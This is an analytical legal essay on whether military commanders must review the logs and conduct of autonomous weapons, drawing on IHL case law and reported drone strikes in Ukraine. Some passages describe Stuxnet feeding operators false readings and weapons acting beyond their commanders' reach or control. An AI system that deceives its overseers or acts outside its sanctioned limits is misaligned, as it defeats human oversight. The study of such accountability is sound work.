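# The commander's duty to inquire into the conduct of autonomous weapons

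## Commanders, autonomous weapons and the problem of too much data

International humanitarian law (IHL), or the law of war, governs conduct in armed conflict. It gives military commanders special responsibilities because they can train, order, watch and punish the people who fight. Commanders have a duty to inquire, which means they must take active steps to find out how their subordinates are behaving. A commander who neglects this duty can stand trial if subordinates have committed crimes.

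Courts developed the rules on a commander's duty to inquire in cases about soldiers and militias. An officer could learn of their crimes from patrol reports, other officers, villagers' complaints or the press. An autonomous weapon may produce more records in a day than a whole staff can read, or it may explode and send back nothing. What the duty requires in either case is unsettled, and by several accounts armies have already begun to use such weapons.

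### Which weapons count

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes IHL, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage (apply force to) targets without further human intervention. Several states share this definition, which appears in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). After a person switches the weapon on, its sensors measure such things as heat, movement, shape or radio signals. It strikes when the readings match a "target profile", a generalised description such as the radar signature of one type of military vehicle. The weapon need not contain artificial intelligence (AI), and the ICRC counts mines as autonomous weapons.

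The awkward part, for a commander, is that the user does not pick the victim. At the moment of activation nobody knows who or what the weapon will strike, or exactly when or where. The ICRC concludes that commanders must assess the lawfulness of every possible strike beforehand, for the whole area and the whole time in which the weapon is active. (The ICRC is also campaigning for a treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest, so its reading of the existing law is not a neutral one.)

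The definition covers machines that pose very different problems. A warship's close-in defence gun poses the least difficulty. Its radar detects an incoming missile, and the gun tracks it and fires faster than a crew could aim. The targets are missiles, civilians are seldom nearby, and a sailor can stop the gun. A captain who wants to know what it did has few firings to look into.

A loitering munition is a small aircraft that circles over an area until it finds something to attack, then dives into it. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026), an article from the law-of-war centre at the US military academy, West Point, places two examples, the Israeli Harop and the Turkish Kargu-2, on the blurred line between supervised and full autonomy. The ICRC counts only "certain" loitering munitions as autonomous weapons. Some weapons are autonomous in one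 mode and not in another, so one has to know how the crew had set the weapon to tell whether it was autonomous.

The third type is software. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (Buchan and Tsagourias, 2020) uses the example of Stuxnet, a computer worm that somebody smuggled into Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, probably on a USB stick. The worm searched the plant's networks for particular models of Siemens controller and reprogrammed them so that the centrifuges spun too fast and for too long, and many broke. It also sent the plant's operators false readings that looked normal. Natanz had no connection to the internet, so the worm could not communicate with whoever had launched it. This makes Stuxnet a very clear example of a weapon that its commander cannot communicate with after launch, although it was not used in an armed conflict and fits the ICRC's wording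 less neatly than a gun does, since that wording is mostly about physical sensors and signatures.

The definition excludes two related technologies. One is a missile or drone that "locks on" to a target a person has already chosen. The other is the decision-support system, software that, in the words of the ICRC's *Frequently asked questions*, processes "vast amounts of data to assist military decision-making". Such software may recommend a target, but a person still has to approve the strike. That approval can be cursory. The Lieber Institute article cites reports that Israeli operators in Gaza approved AI-generated targets in an average of 20 seconds. Even so, an investigator can ask whoever approved the strike what he or she knew. In an autonomous attack, the last person involved is whoever launched the weapon, perhaps hours before the strike.

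According to the ICRC, militaries have so far mostly used autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, usually where there are no civilians and almost always with an operator watching who can intervene. A commander's duty to inquire is not very demanding in these conditions. It becomes demanding when the weapons move over land in large numbers, against targets that resemble civilian objects, and the ICRC sees military investment heading toward such uses.

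### What a commander answers for

Armed forces run on a chain of command, in which orders pass down from senior officers to the soldiers who carry them out, and reports pass back up. With an autonomous weapon, the bottom of the chain includes an operator, who launches or supervises the weapon under the commander's orders.

A war crime is a serious breach of IHL for which an individual can face criminal punishment, such as deliberately attacking civilians. A mistaken attack, in which a weapon hits a person or object that was not a lawful target or that it was not authorised to attack, is not automatically a war crime. Much of the legal difficulty with autonomous weapons arises because a mistaken attack may not be a crime. Buchan and Tsagourias accept that a commander who launches a weapon to kill civilians, or knowing that it will do so in the ordinary course of events, is guilty as a perpetrator.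 They worry about the commander who sends a highly autonomous weapon into a complicated and changing environment, where it chooses its own targets. Prosecutors would struggle to show that this commander intended the crime or knew it would happen.

That is why they turn to command responsibility, a commander's criminal liability for failing to prevent, repress or report subordinates' crimes. Tribunals developed it after the Second World War, and it has three main elements:

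1. There is a superior-subordinate relationship. The commander must have effective control, which means the material ability to prevent or punish the subordinates' crimes. Rank on paper is not enough. (Whether a weapon can itself be a subordinate, or only the people who use it, is in dispute.)
2. The commander knew of the crimes, or the law treats the commander as having known. Different treaties and courts word this second possibility differently.
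3. The commander had the power to take necessary and reasonable steps against the crimes but did not take them. Such steps include preventing or repressing the crimes and handing the matter to the authorities who could prosecute.

The main treaty texts on command responsibility are Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, and Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court. Under Article 86, a subordinate's breach does not clear superiors of "penal or disciplinary responsibility" if they had the required knowledge and did not take all feasible measures to prevent or repress it. Article 87 requires commanders to prevent grave breaches and, where necessary, to suppress and report them. Article 28 adds a requirement that the crimes result from the commander's failure to exercise proper control. The ICRC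 also regards command responsibility as customary law, which applies in civil wars as well as in wars between states.

The commander's everyday duty to supervise is different from criminal liability. The duty applies every day, whether or not anything goes wrong, and Buchan and Tsagourias stress that it does not end once the commander has given the order or fielded the weapon. Criminal liability arises much more rarely. The ICRC's legal factsheet explains that a commander is at risk only after failing in the duty, and even then the other elements have to be present. If an officer reads no reports for a month and, by luck, no subordinate commits a crime, that officer has neglected the duty and may deserve a reprimand, but a war crimes court has nothing to try. An officer who supervises carefully and takes the necessary and reasonable measures is not liable even if a subordinate murders a prisoner.

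Lawyers disagree about what a convicted commander is guilty of. Article 28 makes commanders responsible "for" the crimes of their forces. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held instead that a commander is responsible for his own failure to act, in proportion to the gravity of his subordinates' crimes, in a passage that Buchan and Tsagourias quote with approval. On the tribunal's view, the case centres on how well the commander supervised his forces.

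### A hundred drones a day

In 2020, with cyber weapons in mind, Buchan and Tsagourias pointed out that highly autonomous weapons can choose targets so quickly, and send the commander so much complex data, that the commander may in effect lose the ability to supervise them or step in. A weapon may also be inside a closed network, as Stuxnet was, where the commander cannot reach it.

Buchan and Tsagourias consider when a court could infer that a commander knew what a weapon would do. If the weapon reports its selected target in time for the commander to react, and then attacks a civilian network, the court can reasonably conclude that the commander knew. That conclusion is difficult to reach if the attack follows the report within nanoseconds, because no human could react in that time. They also think a court cannot infer actual knowledge from reports that are incomplete, unintelligible or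 too large to manage. A report that arrives after the attack and reveals a crime does give the commander knowledge, but only of a crime already committed.

If unreadable data does not amount to knowledge, a commander might be legally safer with more of it, or with a weapon that reports nothing. The duty to inquire is the obvious answer, since a commander who must actively seek information cannot simply leave the data unread. But the duty only helps if one can say what the commander should have done with the data.

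Suppose a brigade launches 100 autonomous drones a day. Their software labels objects the sensors detect, for example as "armoured vehicle" or "civilian car". It makes 10,000 of these target classifications a day, and the drones carry out 20 attacks. That is an average of 100 classifications per drone and 500 per attack.

If somebody on the invented brigade's staff spent 30 seconds on each classification, one day's records would take a little over 83 hours to read. That would occupy more than ten people for a full eight-hour shift every day, and 30 seconds may not be enough to tell whether a blurred shape was a tractor. Reviewing the 20 attacks for half an hour each would take ten hours, which two people could manage. So the commander cannot plausibly say that the volume of data made it impossible to look at the attacks, provided that the records of them exist. A drone that explodes on its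 target may destroy its log, the stored record of what it sensed, classified and did, unless it has transmitted the log first. It is harder to say how far the commander must examine the thousands of classifications that led to no attack, some of which may hold the first sign that the software confuses tractors with tanks.

### Two reported cases

The invented brigade is larger than anything described in the two best-known reports of killings by autonomous drones. Both reports became public in 2026 and concern weapons that were out of contact when they struck.

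The earlier attack took place near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in eastern Ukraine in about mid-2024. The original report is a *New Scientist* article of 10 June 2026, listed in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). The claim comes only from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker who spoke at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), which retells the interview, reports that Ukrainian forces sent ten quadcopters to the front in a "Terminator Mode", searching for and attacking targets unaided. "There is no connection to the drone at all," Kokhanovskyy said. He said there was no video either. Human pilots later flew other drones over the area to see what had happened, and the reported toll was "a couple of soldiers,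 one truck".

If that is accurate, the weapons clearly fit the ICRC's definition. But Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test, and Kokhanovskyy makes drones. Ukraine officially bans fully autonomous targeting of people in the final stage of an attack, although officials at the same event spoke of talks with companies about loosening the rules. His description also leaves unclear how selective the drones were. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said, which suggests software that could find a person or a truck but perhaps made no attempt to tell a soldier from a civilian. In that case, the lawfulness of the attack depended almost entirely on what the commander knew about the area before launch. The later flight could show how many bodies and vehicles there were, but not what the ten drones had sensed.

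The second case is better documented but harder to classify. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. *The New York Times* broke the story on 24 August, and the fullest summary of its evidence is *NYT* (2026), by the independent Russian news site Meduza. The drones in the attack had cameras but no antennas. The one that killed the three civilians was flying in a group of about six, and none of them was transmitting. Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin modules inside, which are small computers that cost a few hundred dollars. Ukrainian officials said the module in the Zaporizhzhia drone was unencrypted and contained terrain images for navigation and code that showed which kinds of target the software had learned to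 recognise.

Of these findings, the code is the strongest evidence that the drone selected its own target, but the account of the code comes from the Ukrainian side. The missing antenna shows that nobody was steering the drone, but a drone can fly to a stored location without being able to choose a target. The computer could have been there only for navigation. Nvidia confirmed that the module in the newspaper's photographs was its product, but the photographs were of two other drones, and the wreckage of the one that killed the three does not appear in the article.

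Another question is how much the machine chose. Ruberry (2026) is titled *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, but according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), human operators had picked the particular gas station. The drone looked for its own target only in the last stretch of the flight, using software trained to recognise propane tanks. It still meets the ICRC's definition because no person chose the tank, but people made a considerable part of the decision. The drone never reached a tank, because it failed to get around a building and blew up nearby. On this account, the three people died because the drone failed in flight, and possibly because someone chose to attack a gas station at all, so a commander who searched the drone's classifications for errors might have found none.

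Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) argues in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that when jamming or radio silence cuts a drone off, nobody can verify what it sensed or targeted, even afterwards, and that a commander whose weapon kills unforeseeably while unobserved is unlikely to face prosecution. He may well be right about prosecuting commanders as perpetrators, which requires intent. Command responsibility depends on knowledge and on what the commander failed to do, so his argument applies less to it. His claim about verification is too strong for Zaporizhzhia, where investigators say they learned a good deal from the wreckage. However, the wreckage lay on the Ukrainian side of the front, and the Russian unit would have received nothing from a drone that could not transmit. The unit could still examine its launch orders and its choice of gas station, as well as photographs of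 the aftermath that Ukraine's State Emergency Service had posted on Facebook.

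## How much a commander must find out under the law

Whether a court could punish the Russian unit's commander for not looking at the Zaporizhzhia photographs depends on constructive knowledge, which is knowledge the law attributes to a commander who did not have it. Treaties and courts have worded the rule in several ways since 1945, but most versions amount to one of two tests.

Under the notice test, commanders are liable if they had information available that was alarming enough to require further inquiry and did not follow it up. Under the should-have-known test, they are also liable if they lacked such information because they culpably failed to obtain it. For example, a commander who never reads an autonomous weapon's log, though it contains alarming information, is liable under both tests, while one who culpably failed to arrange for any log to be kept is liable only under the should-have-known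 test.

### The trials after the Second World War

General Tomoyuki Yamashita commanded the Japanese 14th Army Group in the Philippines, where his troops committed atrocities from October 1944 until September 1945. A US military commission in Manila convicted him of failing to control them, and the United States hanged him. The commission called it "absurd" to consider a commander a murderer because one of his soldiers commits a murder. But it held that a commander could be criminally liable where murder and rape were widespread and he made no effective attempt "to discover and control the criminal acts".

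Lawyers still argue about whether the military commission in Manila thought Yamashita knew of his troops' crimes. The UN War Crimes Commission, which published reports of the trials, commented that crimes so widespread were evidence either that he knew of them or that he had failed in a duty to find out how his troops were behaving. These are very different grounds for conviction. According to Fellmeth and Crawford's *"Reason to know" in the international law of command responsibility* (2022), an article in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, the Manila commission had no direct evidence that he knew, but attributed knowledge to him because the crimes were open, systematic and close to where he was.

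Two American trials at Nuremberg are closer to the problem of unread data. In one of them, the Hostage case, General Wilhelm List pleaded that he had not known of many unlawful killings by his subordinates in occupied territory. The judges answered that a commanding general can demand reports on everything within his authority, and must demand more if the reports are incomplete. If he fails to, "he is in no position to plead his own dereliction as a defense". The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), the UN court that tried crimes from the Yugoslav wars, relied on this passage in its Blaškić trial judgment (2000, para. 319).

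The judges in the High Command case, against Wilhelm von Leeb and other German generals, adopted another passage from the Hostage judgment, which says that a general cannot plead ignorance of the reports made to him because "Reports to commanding generals are made for their special benefit." The judges presumed that General von Kuechler had received the numerous reports of illegal executions sent to his headquarters. But they refused to presume that all the accused generals must have known of the crimes in their areas merely because the atrocities were extensive and communications were available. They also required a personal dereliction, a neglect amounting to "wanton, immoral disregard" of what subordinates were doing.

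At Nuremberg, a general could not excuse himself by saying he had not read a report. But someone had decided that the information in those reports was worth telling him and had written it down, which nobody does for most of what a drone records.

The Tokyo tribunal, which tried Japan's wartime leaders, came closest to setting a rule about monitoring. It held that officials and officers responsible for prisoners had to set up a system to prevent ill-treatment and keep checking that it worked. They could not simply accept assurances from the people nearer the prisoners if, for example, frequent reports of crimes should have made them inquire further. Another tribunal in Tokyo, which tried Admiral Soemu Toyoda, asked what he should have learned "by the exercise of ordinary diligence".

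The ICTY's appeals judges did not read these cases as creating a general duty to know, breach of which is a crime, although the cases seem to point that way. In paragraph 229 of the Čelebići appeal judgment (2001), they pointed out that the courts that spoke of a "duty to know" had also found that the accused had some warning. List had received reports, and Hermann Roechling, an industrialist who used forced labour, could not have missed the prisoners' uniforms when he inspected his plants. This is a fair account of the facts, but it gives too little weight to the language of the Hostage judges, who plainly blamed commanders for failing to obtain information as well as for ignoring it.

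### The wording of Article 86(2)

When states negotiated Additional Protocol I in the 1970s, the ICRC proposed making superiors responsible for breaches that they "knew or should have known" about. The United States proposed "should reasonably have known". The conference accepted neither wording, and Article 86(2) instead covers superiors who knew, or who "had information which should have enabled them to conclude", that a subordinate was committing or was going to commit a breach.

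In the Čelebići trial judgment (1998, para. 391), the ICTY took this drafting history as an explicit rejection of the should-have-known test. But Fellmeth and Crawford find too little published debate to explain why the conference changed the wording, and say one can only guess why it added the reference to information. The drafting history is therefore weaker evidence than the tribunal made it seem. Delegates may have wanted to excuse commanders who never looked, or may have thought they were writing the same rule in other words.

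The equally authentic French text refers to information "enabling them to conclude" and omits the "should have" in the English. Delegates said at the time that the difference was not substantive. It could still matter for a log, because the data may enable a trained analyst to draw a conclusion that nobody would expect a brigade commander to draw.

The ICRC's factsheet *Command responsibility and failure to act* warns that a superior who fails to keep himself informed can also be held responsible. But the factsheet cites Rule 153 of the ICRC's study of customary law, which uses the phrase "knew, or had reason to know", and the ICTY has interpreted that phrase more narrowly.

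### Čelebići and Blaškić

Four men were tried for crimes against Bosnian Serb detainees at Čelebići, a prison camp in central Bosnia, according to *Celebici Appeal*, a news report from the Institute for War and Peace Reporting. Prosecutors charged three of them as superiors, under a provision of the ICTY's statute that applied if a superior "knew or had reason to know" of the crimes. They argued that the provision covered superiors who lacked information because of a serious dereliction of their duty to obtain it.

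The trial judges accepted that the post-war cases could support the prosecution, but they had to apply the law as it stood in 1992 and gave great weight to Article 86(2). In paragraph 393 they held that a superior is liable only if "some specific information was in fact available to him" that would put him on notice of offences. Information that indicates a need for further investigation is enough, even if it does not prove that crimes had occurred. The judges made no finding about customary law after 1992.

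On appeal, the ICTY upheld this test. Four paragraphs of the appeal judgment matter most for autonomous weapons:

- Paragraph 226: neglecting to acquire knowledge is not in itself a basis for liability. A commander who fails to stay informed, or "to set up a monitoring system", may face military discipline but not necessarily a criminal conviction. A court may, however, presume knowledge if the commander had the means to find out and deliberately refrained.
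- Paragraph 235: if "had reason to know" means that general information triggers a duty to inquire further, there is "no material difference" between Article 86(2) and the should-have-known standard in some of the post-war cases.
- Paragraph 238: the information can be general, and it can be written or oral. A commander who hears that soldiers were drinking before a mission, or that some are violent or unstable, may already have enough.
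- Paragraph 239: the information need only have been provided or available to the superior. "It is not required that he actually acquainted himself with the information."

In paragraph 239, the judges held that an unread document can count as notice to a superior. They also said that a court must consider the superior's specific situation at the time, and that command responsibility is not strict liability (liability without fault). These points did not affect the outcome for Zejnil Delalić, whose acquittal the prosecution was contesting, because the judges found that he had no authority over the camp. They addressed the question of knowledge because of its general importance.

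Between the two Čelebići judgments, another ICTY trial chamber read the same words more broadly. It was trying Tihomir Blaškić, a commander in the Croatian Defence Council (the Bosnian Croat army), for crimes in the Lašva Valley in central Bosnia. The judges decided that Additional Protocol I had not narrowed the post-war law. They read Article 86 together with Article 87, on the duties of commanders, and adopted the ICRC commentary's view that a commander's role requires being "constantly informed" about how subordinates carry out their tasks. They also drew on the Israeli inquiry into the 1982 massacre in the Sabra and Shatila refugee camps, which found that the Israeli chief of staff should have foreseen the danger of letting a hostile militia into the camps, even though no expert had warned him.

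In paragraph 332 of the *Blaškić* judgment, the ICTY trial judges concluded that a commander who exercised due diligence and still did not know of the crimes has a defence, but one who did not know because he neglected his duties "had reason to know". They convicted Blaškić on all charges and sentenced him to 45 years in prison, according to the ICTY's press release *General Blaskic found guilty on all Charges* (2000).

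The appeals judges overturned this interpretation on 29 July 2004. In paragraph 62 of their judgment, they held that the Čelebići appeal had settled the matter and that the trial chamber's reading "must be corrected accordingly". The paragraph is in *Had reason to know standard*, a collection of rulings kept by the IRMCT, the UN body that took over the tribunal's remaining work. Blaškić received early release the same day, according to the International Crimes Database's *The Prosecutor v. Tihomir Blaškić*, but the definition of knowledge was only one issue in his appeal.

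### How alarming the information must be

The tribunals required information that was "sufficiently alarming" to justify further inquiry. Almost any large force has some information suggesting that something could go wrong, so the notice test would barely limit liability if any such information were enough. The tribunals then had to define how alarming the information must be.

In the case of Pavle Strugar, a Yugoslav general, the forces that attacked Srđ, the hill above Dubrovnik, had unlawfully shelled the city's Old Town before. His trial judges found that before the attack he had reason to know of "a real and obvious prospect" that they would do so again, but held that this was not enough. In their view, he met the knowledge requirement only once the attack had begun and he had notice of a "clear and strong risk". In 2008 the appeals judges called this an error of law. As the IRMCT's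 collection records, they held in paragraph 304 that a commander need only have information alarming enough to put him on notice of a risk and to justify further inquiry, so the risk does not have to be strong.

A superior who knows of past crimes is not automatically on notice of future ones. In Hadžihasanović and Kubura, in 2008, the appeals judges held that knowledge of earlier, unpunished offences by the same group may be alarming enough to put a superior on notice, depending on the circumstances. They added that subordinates are likely to take a failure to punish as acceptance, which increases the risk of new crimes.

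The information must also point to the particular kind of crime at issue. Milorad Krnojelac ran a prison where guards beat detainees. Torture is a beating or other abuse inflicted for certain purposes, such as extracting information. In 2003 the appeals judges held that information about beatings alone did not give Krnojelac reason to know of torture. He needed at least general information suggesting such a purpose. By the same reasoning, a record of mistaken attacks gives a commander reason to know that the weapon is making mistakes, but not necessarily that anybody is committing a crime.

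The appeals chamber of the UN tribunal for Rwanda drew a similar line in the 2002 Bagilishema case, between information about the general situation and information that one's own subordinates might commit crimes. A commander who knows only that image-recognition software sometimes fails seems to have information of the general kind. Learning that this brigade's software has started to confuse tractors with armoured vehicles would bring the commander closer to notice. The chamber also rejected criminal negligence as a separate basis of liability, and advised trial chambers not to describe superior responsibility in terms of negligence.

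### The International Criminal Court

The Rome Statute uses the wording that the 1970s conference had declined. Under Article 28, military commanders are liable if they knew or, "owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known" of the crimes. The test for civilian superiors is more lenient, and they are liable only if they knew or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" the crimes.

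The court first interpreted the test for commanders in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese rebel leader whose troops fought in the Central African Republic in 2002 and 2003. In paragraph 429 of the ICC's 2009 decision confirming the charges, three judges described "should have known" as a form of negligence, a word the Rwanda tribunal had advised judges to avoid. On their reading, a commander has an active duty to find out what the troops are doing, because a lack of information may itself result from negligence. The judges also held that a commander is liable only if the failure to prevent crimes increased the risk that the troops would commit them.

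How much authority this carries is debatable. In International Justice Monitor's *The Doctrine of "Command Responsibility" in the Bemba Case*, the Congolese lawyer Jacques Mbokani criticises the judges for relying on the Blaškić trial judgment without noting that the appeals chamber had rejected the very paragraph they used. He calls this hard to forgive. It is certainly careless, but it does not prove them wrong, since the ICTY was interpreting "had reason to know" and Article 28 has different words. A more serious limitation is that, as Mbokani reports, the judges said they were sending Bemba to trial because he "knew", so they did not need the negligence test. (The later conviction and acquittal turned mainly on the measures he took.)

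Mbokani also argues that the duty to search for information is an obligation of means, not of result. A commander who makes a proper effort to find out but misses the crime has complied.

Newer command responsibility cases may not clarify constructive knowledge. At the Kosovo Specialist Chambers in The Hague, prosecutors argued in February 2026 that Hashim Thaçi, a former president of Kosovo, and three other leaders of the Kosovo Liberation Army had command responsibility for crimes by its fighters. They also argued that the defendants often witnessed or took part in the mistreatment of detainees, according to Prishtina Insight's *Hague Prosecution Insists KLA Leaders on Trial 'Directly Supported' Crimes* (2026). If the judges accept that, they will have evidence of actual knowledge and less need to consider what the men should have found out. European Western Balkans' *The first instance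 verdict to Thaci and others to be announced* (2026) reported that the court had scheduled its first-instance verdict for 16 September 2026.

The test a drone commander would face depends on the court. *Command Responsibility* (Galand, Hunter and Utmelidze, 2016), a guide for criminal lawyers, counted at least 16 member states of the International Criminal Court that had put all or many of Article 28's requirements into national law, and at least 50 others with various provisions on commanders who fail to act. The United States is not a member, and Fellmeth and Crawford point out that its military courts have often required proof of actual knowledge. One case they cite is that of Captain Ernest Medina, whose company carried out the My Lai massacre in Vietnam. An American officer who never opened the log might therefore have a defence in a US military court that would fail at the International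 Criminal Court.

### Whether there are really two tests

Fellmeth and Crawford think lawyers have made the distinction between the "should have known" and "had reason to know" tests more mysterious than it is. In their view, a commander should have known of a crime when he or she had reason to know of it, and had reason to know when ordinary supervision produces information that would alert a reasonable person. It matters whether "produces" covers supervision that never took place. If ordinary supervision would have produced a warning but the commander did not supervise, the ICTY's appeals judges would not normally convict. Fellmeth and Crawford apparently would, so their definition is really the should-have-known test.

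Fellmeth and Crawford (2022) wrote *"Reason to Know" in the Law of Command Responsibility*, a summary of a longer article, after an Australian inquiry into special forces in Afghanistan had largely spared senior officers. They blame both courts and scholars for the confusion that made this possible, and describe the tribunals' rulings as inconsistent and sometimes contradictory. They object above all to the sharp line between a commander who tolerates crimes and one who merely neglects to supervise. Soldiers notice what their commander ignores, so an officer who "does nothing" can tell them that crimes are acceptable as effectively as one who drops a hint.

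They complain that most scholars compare command responsibility with doctrines of ordinary criminal law and overlook how armies train people to obey, rank them rigidly and close them off from outsiders. They single out Guénaël Mettraux, whose book *The Law of Command Responsibility* (2009) takes a much narrower view. They say he would excuse a commander who received contradictory reports and relied on the reassuring one without investigating, even if it turned out to be false. Mettraux regards the knowledge attributed to commanders by a should-have-known test as a "legal fiction" that weakens the principle of personal guilt.

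The argument about signals, that a commander's apparent indifference can make subordinates more reckless, applies to a drone's operators but not to its software. If operators learn that nobody reads the logs, they have less reason to stop a launch that worries them. The argument therefore supports punishing a commander's indifference when people made the harmful choices, but it is much weaker when the software went wrong.

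### An unread log

Suppose the invented brigade, which carries out 20 attacks a day, has two weeks of logs on its server that nobody on the staff has opened. They cover 280 attacks and 140,000 classifications. In nine of the attacks, all in one farming district, the drones hit tractors that the software had labelled as armoured vehicles. The same operator ordered all nine flights, and the logs include a message in which he remarked on the tractors before ordering more flights.

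This table covers only whether the commander had the required knowledge. It assumes that the operator's later launches were war crimes and that the commander could have stopped him but did nothing. (Whether machine errors would be enough without a guilty operator is a separate dispute.) None of the judges above was thinking of machine records, so the answers are inferences from what they held about people.

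| Test | The log sits unread on the server | The brigade never kept a log |
|---|---|---|
| Yamashita commission | Doubtful: nine attacks are far from widespread crimes | Doubtful, for the same reason |
| Hostage and High Command | Met if the log is like a report made to the commander and the neglect is grave | Met if failing to demand reports is grave personal neglect |
| Čelebići appeal | Met if the log was available and its contents alarming | Not met, unless the commander had another warning or deliberately avoided knowing |
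| Blaškić trial (overturned) | Met if not reading it was negligent | Met if not keeping one was negligent |
| ICC, "should have known" | Met if not reading it was negligent | Met if not keeping one was negligent |
| US rulings requiring actual knowledge | Not met | Not met |

The contents look alarming enough to meet the Čelebići test. After Strugar, the prosecution would need to show only a risk that called for inquiry, and repeated strikes on tractors in one district surely qualify. A court that demanded a "substantial likelihood" of another mistake might acquit, because nine mistakes in 280 attacks is about 3 percent and the next attack would probably hit a lawful target. But at that rate, if the mistakes are independent of one another, a day with 20 attacks has a 48 percent chance of including at least one. Under Krnojelac, the operator's message is important, because without it the log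 would be little more than evidence of faulty software.

The log of the first strike could not have helped anyone prevent that strike, but it could give the commander reason to investigate it and to prevent later ones. A prosecutor would have to show that by the fourth launch, say, the brigade already held enough information to cause alarm, and that somebody could have read it before the fifth.

### When reading would take weeks

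One person would need nearly 1,170 hours to review the classifications at 30 seconds each, and 140 hours, or about three and a half working weeks, to review the attacks at half an hour each. It seems harsh to convict somebody on the basis that they knew what was in so many records. Buchan and Tsagourias would not infer actual knowledge from reports too large to manage, but paragraph 239 of the Čelebići appeal judgment applies to commanders who had no actual knowledge, so their point does not settle the matter.

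The rule in paragraph 239 made sense for the information the judges had in mind, such as reports and what a commander hears about his soldiers' drinking. A general could read a report in an evening, and acquitting him because he chose not to would be absurd. If "available" came to mean everything on a hard disk, a commander with a well-equipped brigade would have constructive knowledge of nearly everything its machines recorded. That would be close to the strict liability that the judges said they were not imposing. The Čelebići trial judges, discussing the measures a commander must take, said that international law "cannot oblige a superior to perform the impossible". It would be odd to apply that limit to acting on information but not to reading it.

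For the invented brigade, though, the figure of three and a half weeks is misleading. The staff received the 280 attack records at a rate of 20 a day, few enough for two people to keep up with. The backlog exists because nobody did, and the Hostage judges would not have let a commander rely on his own neglect in that way. The staff also didn't need to study every record in full to become suspicious. If each record ends with a picture of the target, one person could look at all 280 pictures for a minute each in under five hours and see that some of them show tractors.

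Problems in the classifications could be harder to find. If the only sign of trouble had been a slight rise in the number of tractors labelled as armoured vehicles, spread over thousands of records that led to no attack, no reasonable number of readers would have found it by eye. A court should then decide that the log was not "available". The instruction in paragraph 239 to consider the superior's specific situation allows that decision, though a court could still read the word literally. It should ask whether the people and tools the commander had, or could readily have got, would have revealed the warning in time to act on it.

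### Whether raw data is information

Someone defending the commander could go further and argue that a log is not "information" until somebody has analysed it. Article 86(2) refers to information that should have enabled the superior to conclude something, and a column of sensor readings and confidence scores does not enable a brigade commander to conclude anything. In the reports at Nuremberg, a person had already interpreted the information, and the High Command judges declined to presume that a commander had knowledge just because communications were good.

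The prosecution's best reply is in paragraph 238 of the Čelebići appeal judgment. The information need not come in a report from a monitoring system or identify particular crimes. If rumours that soldiers have been drinking can be enough, it would be strange to exclude a video of a burning tractor because no analyst had described it in writing.

Both arguments are right about some data. The video is information as soon as it reaches the server, because any officer who opened it would see what was wrong. The sensor readings may contain the answer, but the staff do not have it until someone analyses them. A sensible reading of Article 86(2) would treat raw data as information if an ordinary member of staff could understand it, either directly or with a working tool that the brigade had. A software warning that nobody opened is nearly the same as an unread report, so it would leave the defence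 very little to argue.

Where the data is stored raises a similar difficulty. A log on the brigade's server is available to the commander, but one on a memory card in a drone that crashed behind enemy lines is not. If the log is on the manufacturer's computers and the brigade could get it by asking, the commander would have to acquire it, and in the ICTY's view neglecting to acquire knowledge is not normally a crime. It is hard to see why a commander's guilt should depend on whose computer holds the file. The should-have-known test avoids this problem, because a court would ask whether a careful commander would have requested the log.

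Paragraph 226 removes part of the legal advantage of using a weapon that records nothing. A commander who switches off logging to avoid learning about mistaken attacks has deliberately refrained from obtaining knowledge, and a court may presume that he or she knew. But the prosecution would have to prove this motive, and radio silence has legitimate military uses, since a drone that does not transmit is harder to detect. If the commander can plausibly say that the silence was for protection, the prosecution would have little evidence to satisfy the notice test unless some other warning reached the brigade. Under Article 28, a court could ask why nobody arranged to recover records later or sent another drone to photograph what the first had hit.

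## Whether the duty applies when the weapon is not a person

In the case of the unread log, the invented operator noticed that the drones were hitting tractors and kept launching them, so there was a person who could have committed a crime. Suppose instead that he followed his launch instructions, believed the software's label of "armoured vehicle" and never learned what the drones had hit. The drones still burn nine tractors, and nobody on the staff has opened the logs. Lawyers disagree about whether the commander has failed to supervise the drone as a subordinate or has only used a tool that went wrong. If the drone is a tool, there may be no crime for the commander to answer for, and a duty to inquire would need some other basis.

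### The weapon as a subordinate

Buchan and Tsagourias consider a soldier a subordinate because he works within a system of command and control, which they define as the staff, communications, procedures, training and legal authority that a commander uses to plan operations, give orders, watch what happens and correct it. In their view, an autonomous weapon works within the same system. Like a soldier, it makes some choices of its own within limits that somebody else has set. The main difference they see is that a commander controls soldiers through personal and institutional means, and weapons through technical ones.

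Buchan and Tsagourias test the comparison between autonomous weapons and human subordinates against ten signs of effective control that the International Criminal Court's trial judges listed in the 2016 Bemba judgment. These include the power to give orders, to make sure forces carry them out, and to send forces into battle and withdraw them. They find a counterpart for most of the ten. A commander can restrict a weapon to certain targets, places and hours, watch it in real time, change its instructions or switch it off.

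Soldiers who ignore orders are a sign that their commander has lost control. Buchan and Tsagourias think a weapon that hits the wrong target is still under command, because it has carried out the order but processed the information in a way the commander did not expect. They make an exception for a "rogue" weapon that pursues a goal entirely outside the commander's framework, and say the commander would have no command responsibility for it. They also accept that effective control is doubtful when a weapon acts too quickly to supervise or operates where nobody can reach it.

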